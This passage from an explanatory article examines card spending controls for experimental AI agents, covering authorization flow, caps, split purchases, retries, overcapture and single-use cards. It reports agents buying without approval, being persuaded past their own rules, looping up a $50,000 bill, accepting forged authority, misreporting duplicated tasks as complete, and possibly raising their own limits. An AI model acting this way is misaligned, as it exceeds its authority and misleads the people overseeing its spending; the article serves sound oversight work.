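# Spending Caps, Prepaid Cards and Virtual Payment Controls for Experimental AI Agents

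## How an AI agent pays, and who can refuse the payment

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching the web, filling in forms and sending messages. Some agents can also buy things. Spending controls are rules and mechanisms that limit how much money an agent can spend or owe. Most began as controls on human employees and shoppers, and researchers now apply them to agents whose behavior they cannot fully predict.

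Researchers need these controls for live agent experiments, in which an agent acts on real websites, services or people rather than in a simulation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early one, in which Claude ran a small office shop for about a month in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses. Andon Labs later gave another agent, Luna, a corporate credit card and let it set up a store in San Francisco, according to blooloop, a trade publication for visitor attractions. A third agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Mona had less than $5,000 left of its budget of more than $21,000 after about four weeks, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs.

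An agent can lose money through its own error, through manipulation by someone it deals with, or through a loop that keeps buying.

AI agents can make very simple purchasing errors. In the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a reporter asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without the reporter's approval. Newer agents still make such errors. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes one that added 72 eggs to a grocery order from a list with no eggs on it, and found no note explaining why. The Stockholm café's agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that none of its dishes use.

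A customer or seller can manipulate an agent through persuasion alone. Anthropic and Andon Labs repeated the shop experiment in a newsroom, as described in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The agent, nicknamed Claudius, wrote early on that it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions." The staff then talked it into buying one for marketing purposes, and it gave the console away. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) found that nine of 12 models fell for a simulated seller's trap at least once.

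An agent that keeps retrying a failed step can lose money quickly. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, summarizes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial-services company's agent was reconciling accounts when it met a corrupted empty value. The formatting tool it called failed, and the agent kept retrying to force a correction, though nobody had attacked it. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to online services and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. This was a commercial system, but an experimental agent that can pay for services could fail in the same way.

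### The path of a $40 purchase

Suppose a researcher's agent buys a $40 box of coffee filters from an online store with a virtual card, which exists only as a number, an expiry date and a security code. A virtual card can be either credit or prepaid. With a credit card, the issuer (the bank or company that provides the card) pays the store and the cardholder owes the issuer. With a prepaid card, payments come out of money the cardholder loaded in advance.

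The purchase then runs as follows.

1. The agent enters the card number, expiry date and security code on the store's checkout page. Any program that has these details can do the same, which makes them a payment credential: a secret that lets its holder pay.
2. The store's payment software sends the details to the store's bank. The bank forwards them to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which acts as the router in the process that Stripe's *How credit card transaction processing works* sets out. Stripe is a payments company that also issues cards.
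3. The network passes an authorization request to the issuer. According to Increase, a company that provides banking and card services to other businesses, the request must contain the card number, the expiry date and the amount. Nothing on that short list identifies the goods, so the issuer may know that a store wants $40 without knowing that the money is for coffee filters.
4. The issuer approves or declines within seconds. For the cards Stripe issues, Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* lists the checks: whether the balance is sufficient, whether the card is active, and whether the customer's spending controls allow the charge. The customer can also have its own server make the final decision. An approval is called an authorization.
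5. The issuer places a hold on $40. If the balance was $100, the agent can now spend $60. The money itself has not moved, as Stripe's *Card authorization explained* points out; the issuer has only confirmed that it is available.
6. The store collects the money, a step called capture. It sends its approved charges in a batch to the network, which sorts them and sends them on to the issuers. On Stripe's cards the purchase usually settles one to two days after the authorization, according to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*.

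If the store cancels the charge or never captures it, the hold eventually ends and the $40 returns to the available balance. Most authorizations expire in five to ten days.

The issuer's decision in step 4 is the last point at which anyone on the researcher's side can reliably refuse the payment. Once the issuer approves the charge, the store decides when to collect, and Stripe says that captures on previously approved authorizations always succeed. If the researcher notices the coffee filters an hour later and freezes the card, that will block the agent's next purchase, but the researcher will still pay for this one unless the store agrees to cancel. The store may even collect more than $40, which is a problem to address when setting limits.

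The issuer also does not always make the decision itself. If Stripe times out or hits an error when responding to the network, the network may approve the charge in its place, based on settings the customer chose in advance. Stripe then holds no funds for the charge, but the store might still capture it. This is probably rare, but it means that a charge can get past even the strongest point of refusal.

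### Four places to put a limit

Suppose the researcher wants the agent to spend no more than $30, but the agent tries to buy the $40 filters. Whether the purchase fails depends on where the researcher set the limit, which could be in the agent's instructions, in software that holds the payment credential for the agent, at the issuer, or in the balance itself.

An agent's instructions can include a spending limit, but no step in a card payment checks it. In the first Project Vend shop, the instructions told Claude that there was room for about 30 of each product, that its orders should not be excessively larger than this, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The model reads limits like these along with the rest of its text. They are easy to write and often work. But if the agent enters the card details for a $40 purchase that exceeds its limit, the store, the network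 and the issuer still receive a valid card and a $40 charge, and the payment goes through.

The agent may misread the text, or a customer may argue the agent out of following it, as with the PlayStation. The text can also drop out of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can work with at once. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes an agent that behaved on a small test inbox but lost its original instruction on its owner's much larger real one. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. A total budget is especially fragile because the agent has to remember what it has already spent. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that when old orders leave the café agent's context window, "she completely forgets what she has ordered in the past." An agent in that state could keep each day's spending within a $30 total budget and still exceed that total many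 times over.

**Software that holds the credential.** Here the agent has no card details. It asks another program to pay, and that program first checks the request against the limit. *APEX* (2026) describes a research system of this type, modeled on India's UPI payment network, for agents that buy access to online services. The system checks each payment against request limits and a daily budget, then issues a signed token after payment that expires and works only once. Y Combinator's *Allowance* presents a commercial version, in which the agent receives a one-time virtual card with built-in limits and never sees the user's real card number. With a $30 limit, such software would stop the payment request for the filters before it reached the store.

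This works only if the software is the agent's only way to spend the money. If the agent can open a file or email that contains the card number, it can pay directly at a checkout page, and the software's limit doesn't apply to that payment.

The researcher can record the $30 limit with the issuer, which then declines the $40 request in step 4. The agent takes no part in that check, so the limit applies even if the agent has forgotten it or a seller has persuaded the agent to overspend.

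How well a spending limit works depends on who can change it. *Agent cards*, from the US financial technology company Mercury, describes cards whose spending limit only a human can set or raise, and which an agent cannot unfreeze. By contrast, Anthropic's *Privacy.com* listing describes a connector that lets Claude create virtual cards, unpause them and update their spending limits. Stripe also lets customers with the right access ask an agent to create cards. These functions are useful for office administration, but in an experiment an agent that can call them can remove its own limit, which leaves the researcher relying on instructions again.

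If a researcher loads $30 onto a prepaid card with no linked account or credit to cover a shortfall, the issuer declines a $40 charge for insufficient funds. The issuer also subtracts a hold from the available balance when it authorizes a purchase, so the agent cannot commit the same $30 to a second store before the first collects.

An agent's card may be able to draw on more money than the researcher has in mind. Stripe checks a card's charges against the customer's balance for card issuing, and one balance can fund many cards. If a laboratory keeps $5,000 there for other purposes, the balance won't stop the agent until it has spent $5,000. An automatic top-up would weaken this limit further.

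A starting balance can also be just a number in the agent's instructions or accounts. In the newsroom experiment, Claudius began with $1,000 and at one point was more than $1,000 in the red. If "in the red" means a balance below zero, the starting balance was a bookkeeping entry and someone else's money covered the shortfall.

### Caps, approvals and reviews

Controls also differ in when they act and how much judgment they involve. A spending cap is a limit that a program enforces automatically. Approval means a person or another program decides on each purchase before payment. Review means someone examines payments afterwards.

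A cap is cheap and quick, and it applies the same limit every time, whatever anyone argues. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* notes that a human employee can ask for an exception, while an agent's card just declines. But a cap also allows any purchase small enough to fall under it. In the newsroom's second round, Claudius could place orders of up to $80 on its own. The limit didn't affect the prices it charged, and the reporters soon got everything for free again.

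Human approval can catch a bad purchase at any price. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that in the later stage of the office experiment, Claudius had no payment interface, so it always had to check with a human before buying. But an inattentive approver can let a bad purchase through. In the newsroom's first round, a human also had to approve each purchase, yet the PlayStation still arrived. The 72 eggs may be a similar case, since the agent's message refers to the cart its user "checked out."

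Using a second AI as the approver has worked worse. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, which granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic observed that the two shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. In the newsroom, a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the manager's authority. Claudius flagged them as an apparent fraud. The manager at first demanded proof but eventually accepted them.

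Human approval also takes time and money. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measured a median agent payment of $0.007 and found that one human review costs 143 times as much, or about $1. That is 2.5% of the price of the $40 filters and probably worth paying, but it is far too much for a purchase of a fraction of a cent. Stripe applies default settings if the customer's server doesn't answer an authorization request within two seconds, which is too little time for a person to review the purchase. A human approver therefore has to act earlier, before the agent receives the card details or before the software holding them pays.

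Reviewing a purchase after it is made cannot prevent it, but can recover money and stop the next mistake. Stripe's customers can compare the amount a store collected with the amount they authorized, freeze the card, and dispute a charge within 110 days. The newsroom sent the PlayStation back. Better records make disputes easier to settle. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol that records what each party to a transaction saw, but criticizes such records because they do not stop an agent from buying something its user never approved.

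A review at the end of the day would have found the loop's $50,000 bill but not prevented it. Churchill argues for a ceiling that halts the agent, which seems right, but the ceiling has to apply to total spending, not just to each purchase. The accounting agent's calls averaged a little over $3 each. If each had been a separate card payment, a limit of $40 per purchase would have let all 15,000 through.

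## Per-transaction, periodic and total limits

How much a spending limit allows depends on both its amount and the period it covers. Card issuers offer per-transaction, periodic and total limits, often on the same card.

A per-transaction limit is the largest single charge the issuer will approve. It does not restrict how many charges the agent makes. Stripe calls it a per-authorization limit, which is more exact because the issuer compares the limit with the amount the store asks it to approve, not the amount the store later collects.

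A periodic limit is the most the issuer will approve within a day, a week, a month or a year. It slows spending, but the full amount becomes available again when the next period starts, so an agent with a $300 monthly limit can spend $3,600 in a year.

A total limit is the most the issuer will approve over the life of the card. It never resets, so it comes closest to what most researchers mean by a budget. Stripe offers it as an "all time" interval in its card settings.

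### How Stripe applies limits

A business that issues cards through Stripe can set spending limits on a card or on a cardholder, the person or company the card belongs to. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a cardholder's limits apply to combined spending on all of that cardholder's cards. If a researcher gives one agent three cards with daily limits of $50 each, the agent can spend $150 a day, but a $50 daily limit on the cardholder would cap the total at $50. A card's limit also counts spending on any card it replaces, so replacing a card doesn't give the agent a new allowance.

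When limits overlap, the strictest one applies. Stripe's guidance on cards for agents combines a limit of $100 per authorization with one of $1,000 a month. An agent with that card could spend its monthly $1,000 on ten purchases of $100 or a thousand of $1. The per-authorization limit caps the cost of a single mistake.

If the customer sets no spending limits, Stripe caps a new card at $500 a day, or $15,000 over 30 days. It also declines any single authorization above $10,000. Customers cannot change that ceiling in their settings, but Stripe's support staff can switch off either default on request. These limits may suit a business but are far too high for most experiments.

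Stripe applies its default $500 daily cap when the customer has set no limits, so a researcher who sets only a $50 limit per purchase seems to lose the daily cap. The agent could then make 200 purchases of $50 in one day and spend $10,000, if the account held that much. Setting both a per-purchase limit and a total limit is safer.

A researcher can also limit spending at certain categories of business. Stripe's example is a card limited to $40 a week at fast-food restaurants. That limit doesn't restrict spending elsewhere, so a cap on all of an agent's spending should be set without specifying any categories.

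### Splitting one purchase into several

Suppose an agent with a $50 limit per purchase tries to buy $75 worth of shipping boxes, and the issuer declines the order. The agent then buys $40 worth, and another $35 worth a few minutes later. The issuer approves both charges because each is below $50.

An agent that buys a smaller quantity after a decline and comes back for the rest may not be trying to get around the limit. This is a sensible way to finish the task, and the agent can't tell from the decline that the researcher meant the limit to cover the whole order.

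Employees also split purchases to get around limits on purchasing cards, and public auditors have looked for this for years. The inspector general of the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) defines a split purchase as one that a cardholder separates into two or more transactions to get around a purchase threshold or avoid bidding rules. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) describes a cardholder with a $5,000 limit who paid the same merchant $3,209.77 and then $2,584.94 one minute later, for a total of $5,794.71. Both payments were for one truck shipment to a presidential library, and the merchant put them on one invoice. The auditors found this one case in a sample of 49 high-risk transactions. The inspector general had recommended better checks for split purchases in 2019, but the agency had not put them in place by August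 2025.

The Municipality of Anchorage Office of Internal Audit's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) found at least 18 purchases, worth $129,327.79, that employees had split into 51 transactions. One cardholder with a $2,500 limit paid a $4,165 invoice as two charges of $2,082.50. The auditors chose which transactions to examine, so these figures do not show how common splitting was among the city's roughly 41,000 card transactions in 2024.

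The employees' explanations show why an issuer can't easily stop this. They told the auditors they thought the purchases were allowed because they took place on different days or the items were for different uses. But the city's rules treat similar items as one purchase, and tables, chairs, desks and file cabinets all count as furniture. Deciding whether two charges make up one purchase therefore takes an invoice, some knowledge of what the items are for, and a rule about what counts as similar. The issuer usually has only the amounts, times and merchant's name.

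Anchorage's auditor recommended that the city consider suspending the cards of people who split purchases, and the city plans to search its transaction reports for suspected cases. Both measures come after the money is spent, but an experimenter can stop a split purchase partway through by adding a total limit. If the agent's card allows $50 per purchase and $60 in total, the issuer approves the $40 order of boxes and declines the $35 one.

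A total limit on one card is not enough if the agent can use several. In Anchorage, four employees in one department bought drones and accessories on separate cards, in 13 transactions over ten days, for $37,813.51. Teams of agents can also exceed a task's limit together while each stays within its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) has an example in which a task permits one purchase but two agents buy one item each. On Stripe, a researcher can deal with this by issuing all the agents' cards to one cardholder and setting the total limit on that cardholder.

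### Limits that reset

Stripe starts every date-based period at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in San Francisco in winter.

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco gives an agent a $300 monthly limit that resets at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. local time on November 30. The agent spends $300 on shelving at 3:50 p.m. that day and another $300 at 4:10 p.m. It has spent $600 in 20 minutes, all within November in local time.

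Stripe's guidance on cards for agents instead describes periodic limits as applying over a "rolling" period. Under a truly rolling limit, the issuer would add up the previous month's spending at every request and would decline the purchase at 4:10. The midnight UTC rule is more specific and allows more spending, so a researcher should plan for it unless a test shows otherwise.

The most an agent can spend under a periodic limit is the limit multiplied by the number of calendar periods the experiment overlaps, which can be more than the experiment's length suggests. In a non-leap year, a 30-day experiment that begins on January 31 ends on March 1. It overlaps three calendar months, so a $300 monthly limit would allow $900. Similarly, a one-week experiment that starts at noon UTC overlaps eight days, so under Stripe's default limit of $500 a day, the agent could spend $4,000 rather than $3,500.

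This makes periodic limits a poor substitute for a total limit in a short experiment. They are more useful in a long one, such as having an agent run a shop, where they keep an agent that goes wrong from spending the whole budget before anyone checks the account the next day.

### Purchases that arrive together

The issuer has to track spending on a card to enforce a periodic or total limit. Stripe adds up spending on what it calls a "best-effort" basis, and the total can lag behind the latest purchase by up to 30 seconds.

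An agent has a card with a $100 daily limit and has spent nothing that day. It makes two $60 purchases five seconds apart. If the recorded total is still zero when the second request arrives, Stripe approves it, and the agent has spent $120.

A delay in updating the total matters more when the agent can pay quickly. An agent that fills in checkout pages in a browser will rarely complete more than one or two purchases in 30 seconds. Software that calls paid services can be much faster. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill made more than 120 calls every 30 seconds. If each had been a $50 card payment, a 30-second delay could have let through more than $6,000 beyond the limit. A low per-transaction limit reduces this overspending by capping the size of each charge.

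The standard remedy in software is to reserve the money before approving the payment. The system subtracts the requested amount from the remaining allowance in a single step that no other request can interrupt, and approves the payment only if the subtraction succeeds. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking whether an agent may commit its organization to a payment, illustrates the problem with a company agent that has $5,000 of its monthly allowance left when two $4,000 payments come up for approval at the same moment. Each payment fits within the allowance, but together they exceed it. Once the system has reserved $4,000 for one payment, only $1,000 remains, so the other fails.

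A researcher can build a simple version of this on top of a Stripe card. If the customer's own server makes the final decision on each authorization, it can keep a running total and update it before responding. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, such a record also has to include requests whose outcomes are still unknown. If a payment may have gone through, the system should count it as spent until the outcome is known.

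### Retries after an apparent failure

An agent can also buy the same thing twice by accident. Suppose an agent with a $50 limit per purchase orders a $40 box of coffee filters. The issuer approves the charge, but the store's page freezes before showing a confirmation. The agent sees an error and orders again. The issuer approves the second charge too, and the researcher pays $80 for two boxes.

Duplicate payments seem to be common. In the simulated marketplace that Chen and colleagues built, they were the main failure in 55 of the 175 failed payment runs, though in some of those the seller probably asked for a second payment.

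An error message often doesn't contain enough information for the agent to know what to do. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that a request that times out may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. Retrying completes the purchase if the request failed and duplicates it otherwise.

When a payment returns an error, the same model may check whether it went through before retrying on one occasion and not on another. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) twice gave one model a payment that had gone through but returned an error. The model sent the $200 again in one run, paying twice, but checked first in the other and paid only once.

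*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs of office tasks, such as billing customers, with some requests made to fail or time out. The instructions normally asked for every action to happen exactly once. When the agents could look up what had happened to a request, the strongest models almost always did, and they duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs. Weaker models duplicated an action in 18% of runs.

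The strongest models did much worse when the original request was still on its way. In 56% of runs, they looked it up, found nothing because it had not arrived, and sent it again, so both requests took effect. Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. A late payment looks exactly like a failed one until it arrives, so an agent that retries failed payments will also repeat a late one if the delay is long enough. Waiting works when the longest delay is short and known. In one version of the simulation, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and even waiting an hour per run prevented fewer duplicates than changing the service itself.

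That change is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out the request once and returns the original result for any repeat with the same label. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, the agents used them in 98% of runs, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the benefit came from the service rather than the agent's judgment. Software that silently retried failed requests for the agent cut the share of runs with no missing or repeated actions from 72% to 50%.

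Idempotency keys work only if the seller supports them, and an agent that types card details into an ordinary checkout page usually has no way to attach one. Even protocols designed for agent payments do not always require them. In the formal models of *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), one draft protocol adds a payment to the amount spent before it returns a reply. If the reply gets lost and the agent retries without a stable key, the protocol can count the same payment twice against the agent's allowance. Another protocol requires a key when software calls its web interface but makes it optional when an agent connects through MCP, a common standard for linking language models to outside tools. These are weaknesses in the written designs and do not show that anyone has lost money this way.

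The issuer's records are a partial substitute. An approval appears in the card's list of pending authorizations within seconds, so that list is probably better evidence than the store's order page. A researcher could have the agent, or the software around it, read the list before any second attempt. Relying on the agent to report a duplicate is unwise, since agents in Li's experiment reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

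A total limit caps the cost of any duplicates that remain. Stripe counts authorizations as well as captures toward a limit. With a total limit of $100, two attempts to buy the $40 filters leave $20, so the issuer declines a third even if the store has not yet collected payment for the first two. A single-use card may stop the repeat sooner, depending on what its issuer counts as a single payment.

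### When the limit changes partway through

A researcher may lower a limit during an experiment, but the agent, or the software that makes its payments, may still be using the old figure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example. A company authorizes a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Negotiations with the seller's agent take a few days because of server maintenance. During that time, somebody at the company realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the access-control system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

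Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask for confirmation before committing to the final deal, and that the marketplace could allow a cooling-off period. A limit at the card issuer also helps. Stripe evaluates its spending controls at each authorization request, so if the company had cut its limit to $10,000, the lower limit would apply to a payment made days later. The issuer would decline the charge, though the company might still owe the seller for a deal its agent had accepted.

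Lowering a limit works only if the researcher lowers it where payments are approved or declined. The risk comes from copies of the limit, such as a figure in the agent's instructions or a spending permission that software issued at the start and never checks again.

### Why the final charge can exceed the limit

Lowering a limit or freezing a card doesn't affect charges the issuer has already approved. Spending controls and card status don't apply at capture, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, and the store can capture more than the issuer approved.

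Restaurants are the familiar example. The issuer approves the bill, the customer adds a tip, and the restaurant captures the larger amount. Stripe warns that tips and fees can arrive later and push spending over a limit. Card networks permit such differences, which the industry calls overcapture, and the permission extends well beyond restaurants. Airwallex, a payments company that issues cards to businesses, lists the amounts it has to honor in Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures*:

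| Type of purchase | Extra the merchant may capture | Most it could collect after a $50 approval |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, bars, taxis, hairdressers and spas | Up to 20% | $60 |
| Hotels and cruise lines | Up to 15% | $57.50 |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $125 |
| Other purchases the cardholder makes online or by phone | Up to 15% | $57.50 |

The last row matters most for experiments because agents buy mainly from online stores. An agent that spends a $500 total limit online could cost the researcher $575 if every store used its full allowance, which is unlikely but within the rules. Airwallex tells customers that the final charge can exceed the spending limit and leave the balance below zero. Checkout.com gives similar figures for Visa payments outside the European Economic Area in its merchant guide, *Overcapture a payment*, and warns that exceeding them can lead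 to fees and more disputes.

Some merchants exceed the allowance anyway. Stripe's guidance on cards for agents gives the example of a store that gets approval for $75 and then settles for $92, about 23% more. The customer can dispute only the extra $17. Stripe's *Dispute reasons* adds that for some types of merchant, network rules allow some overcapture or rule out this kind of dispute. A restaurant that turned a $75 approval into a $90 charge would be within its 20% allowance, so the researcher would probably have to pay.

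Exchange rates can have a similar effect. When an agent buys something in a foreign currency, Stripe converts the price at the network's daily rate and holds that amount, but the amount isn't final until the store captures the payment.

Hotels often request extra money through an incremental authorization, which the issuer can refuse. If a hotel has a $100 hold on a card and the guest orders $20 of room service, the hotel can send a new request for the extra $20. Stripe lets the customer approve or decline it like any other request. In an overcapture, the merchant collects the extra amount without sending a new request, so the issuer learns of it only at collection.

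Merchants can also submit a charge without an approved authorization, which is called a force post. The merchant may never have asked for approval, or may have asked and been declined. A typical example is a snack bought on an airplane, where the payment terminal often has no internet connection and sends its charges after landing. Procurify, whose purchasing software comes with cards issued through Stripe, explains in *Spending card (negative balance)* that customers can't block these charges because some of them are legitimate. Stripe takes the money from the customer's balance and pays the merchant, even if this leaves the card below zero. HCB, which provides accounts and cards to nonprofit groups, tells its developers the same in *Card transactions* and names force posts as the reason some groups' balances go negative.

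Force posts are probably rare in ordinary online shopping, since a merchant that charges a card without approval is likely to lose a dispute. But the possible loss has no fixed ceiling, because a force post has no approved amount to start from, whereas overcapture is usually a percentage of one. Researchers who use Stripe can check before an experiment begins whether the laboratory's alerts and accounts would pick up a force post. Stripe's *Create a test-mode force capture* describes a tool that simulates one of any amount on a test card.

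### Deadlines for captures and disputes

Some stores take weeks to capture a payment, and researchers have limited time to dispute a charge. The dispute deadlines below come from Stripe's *Issuing disputes*. The seven-day figure and the 13-month deadline come from Stripe's *Transactions that were incorrectly or defectively executed, belatedly executed or not executed*.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
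| Capture in most industries | Should happen within 7 days of authorization |
| Capture by hotels, airlines and car rental companies | Up to 31 days after authorization |
| Visa dispute over a missing or exceeded authorization | 65 days |
| Visa dispute over fraud or most processing errors | 110 days from the transaction |
| Mastercard dispute over authorization, a wrong amount or a duplicate | 80 days from the transaction |
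| Report of an error that Stripe caused | 13 months from the debit |

Closing a card at the end of an experiment therefore does not finalize the total spent. If the agent booked a hotel on the last day, the charge could arrive a month later. Letting the card expire does not block all new charges, because Stripe permits recurring authorizations, such as subscription renewals, on expired cards. The researcher has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder to block them.

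A merchant can also capture a payment after the hold on the money has ended. Suppose an agent has a $300 balance and orders $200 of custom signs. The authorization expires before the sign maker collects the money, so Stripe returns the $200 to the available balance, and the agent spends $250 on something else. When the sign maker then collects its $200, the agent has spent $450 from a $300 balance. Stripe's rules provide for captures after an authorization has expired. The researcher may be able to dispute the late charge for lacking a valid authorization, but has to pay first, because a customer can dispute only a captured charge, not a hold.

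The 110-day dispute period in Stripe's guidance for agents is too long for the problems in this section, since a researcher has only 65 days to dispute an overcapture on a Visa card. Disputes usually take 30 to 90 days, and the customer can submit each one only once and can't change the evidence afterward. Networks also set minimum amounts, so a small excess may not be worth pursuing. It makes sense to compare authorized and captured amounts every week rather than wait until the experiment ends.

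Disputes are a weak remedy for duplicate purchases caused by an agent's retries. The duplicate category covers processing errors, such as a store charging twice for one order, and Stripe says a customer might lose if there is proof that the two transactions were for different purchases. An agent that ordered the coffee filters again after an error has placed two orders. If the store shipped two boxes, the researcher will probably have to send one back and ask for a refund.

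## Single-use cards and prepaid balances

A researcher usually needs both a single-use card, which limits how many payments an agent can make, and a prepaid balance, which limits how much money it can spend.

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a single-use card with no spending limit to buy a $40 box of coffee filters. If the agent orders a $450 espresso machine instead, the issuer will probably approve the charge, because it is the card's first payment. The card then stops working, but the researcher still owes the $450.

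Now suppose the agent has an ordinary virtual card that draws on a $100 prepaid balance. It can't buy the espresso machine, but after it buys the filters, it could spend the remaining $60 on duplicate orders or a subscription, and any store or thief with the card number could try to charge the card. A single-use card with a $45 limit deals with both problems and leaves a little room for tax and shipping.

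### What counts as one payment

Stripe can cancel a virtual card automatically after a set number of payments, according to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*. A researcher can set the number to one for a single-use card or to five for a card that covers five purchases.

Counting payments is harder than it sounds. Many businesses test a card with a charge of $1 or less that they never collect. If Stripe counted these tests, it would often cancel a single-use card before the agent could buy anything. Its rules are therefore:

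- An approved authorization of more than $1 counts as a payment immediately.
- An authorization of $1 or less counts only if the store captures it.
- A force post counts.
- A declined request does not count.
- A card can have only as many uncaptured authorizations of $1 or less as it has permitted payments, so a single-use card can have one.

Stripe gives five scenarios for a single-use card:

| What happens | How Stripe responds |
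|---|---|
| A store requests $25, but there isn't enough money. A $10 request follows. | Declines the $25, approves the $10 and cancels the card |
| A store tests the card with $1, tests it again with $1, then requests $15 | Approves the first test, declines the second, approves the $15 and cancels the card |
| A store requests $1 for an actual purchase and captures it | Cancels the card when the store captures the $1 |
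| A store submits a $5 force post | Processes it and cancels the card |
| A store gets approval for $15, which leads Stripe to cancel the card. A $5 force post follows. | Pays the $5 as well, because network rules require it |

A single-use card solves two of the problems that per-transaction limits don't. An agent can't split the $75 order of shipping boxes, because Stripe cancels the card after the first payment. If an agent reorders the coffee filters after an error, the second payment will be declined, as long as the agent uses the same card.

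But even a single-use card can be charged twice. In the last scenario, the cardholder pays $20 on a card meant for one $15 payment and might have to dispute the extra $5. Stripe's rules also seem to allow a smaller overcharge. A store could test the card with $1, charge $15 for the purchase, and then capture the $1 too, since captures of approved authorizations always succeed. The extra cost is at most $1 on a single-use card, or $10 on a card that allows ten payments.

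The $1 threshold can also cause a purchase to fail. Spendesk, which provides cards and spending software to businesses, says in *Lifespan and FAQ of our single-use cards* that merchants' test charges are usually one or two euros, dollars or pounds. Under Stripe's rules, a $2 test would count as the card's one payment, so Stripe would cancel the card before the store could charge for the goods. The agent would then need another card. A researcher who expects to issue replacements should set a total limit on the cardholder, so that each new card doesn't increase the amount the agent can spend.

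Spendesk warns that a test charge may also cause a payment to fail if the card holds only the purchase price, because the charge ties up part of the money. It recommends asking for slightly more than the price.

Other issuers have different rules for closing single-use cards. According to *Single Use Cards*, Privacy.com, which sells virtual cards to consumers, closes a card as soon as it authorizes a first charge of more than $1. If the first request is a successful $0 check, or fails for any reason, the card stays open for another 24 hours so that its owner can try again. A declined request on a Stripe card doesn't start a 24-hour limit. According to *Cards*, Lithic, which issues cards for other businesses, closes a single-use card at the first successful authorization. If that includes a store's test charge, the test would use up the card.

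Time limits also vary. In the European Economic Area and the UK, a Spendesk single-use card expires 15 days after someone opens its details without using it, or four days after the first authorization. Spendesk's US cards, which come from a different issuer, can stay valid for up to four years if nobody uses them. An agent that opened its European card's details and then spent three weeks comparing suppliers could no longer pay with that card. An unused US card could still work long after the experiment ended.

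A researcher can learn most of this by making a few small purchases with a card before giving one to an agent.

### Free trials and recurring charges

A merchant can check that a card is valid without requesting any money, for example when somebody signs up for a free trial of a subscription service. This is called a card verification or zero-amount authorization. Stripe approves these checks by default if they pass basic security tests, and its customers have to contact support to see them.

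A spending limit can't stop a $0 check, and the researcher may not find out about the trial until the first bill arrives.

Suppose an agent signs up for a 14-day trial of design software that costs $30 a month afterwards. The software company checks the card with a $0 authorization, then requests $30 two weeks later. Under Stripe's rules, the check probably does not use up a single-use card, so the $30 would be its first payment. If the money is available, Stripe approves the charge and cancels the card, which blocks the second month's charge. On a Privacy.com single-use card, the $30 request would fail because the card would have closed 24 hours after the check.

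A total limit below $30 would also block the first bill on either card. But a declined charge doesn't necessarily end the subscription, and the company may still claim the money.

With a card that allows many payments, the subscription can continue even after the card expires, until the researcher cancels the card. Replacing the card may not stop an agent's subscriptions. When a customer renews or replaces a physical card, Lithic sends the new details to Mastercard's Automatic Billing Updater, which participating merchants can use to update their saved card details, so the subscriptions could move to the new card. Lithic describes this only for physical cards.

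### Canceled cards and locked cards

Canceling a card on Stripe is permanent, so the researcher has to issue a new one if the agent needs to pay for something else. The store can still send a refund to a canceled card, and Stripe says such refunds often go to the customer's bank account or a replacement card. Closing a card on Lithic is also permanent, and Lithic has a separate "paused" status that declines charges until someone resumes the card.

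Some products called single-use cards can be reused after the first payment. Fluz, which issues virtual cards that software can create, has a setting that locks a card once a transaction completes. Anyone with access to the card can unlock it, and it will then approve charges again if there is money left under its limit. Fluz says the setting doesn't guarantee that a second payment will be blocked.

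Fluz recommends combining the lock with a lifetime spending limit equal to the expected charge, because a daily or monthly limit would reset and make more money available on an unlocked card. It also recommends setting an early date for the card to lock even if unused, since the card would otherwise stay open for 47 months. Even with these limits, a verification check can trigger the lock before the real purchase.

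An agent that can call the unlock function might unlock its card to finish a task, so a researcher should remove that function from the agent's tools or use cards that close permanently. A reversible lock is still useful when only a person can undo it, for example to pause a shop's spending for an afternoon while someone looks into a strange order.

### When a prepaid balance runs out

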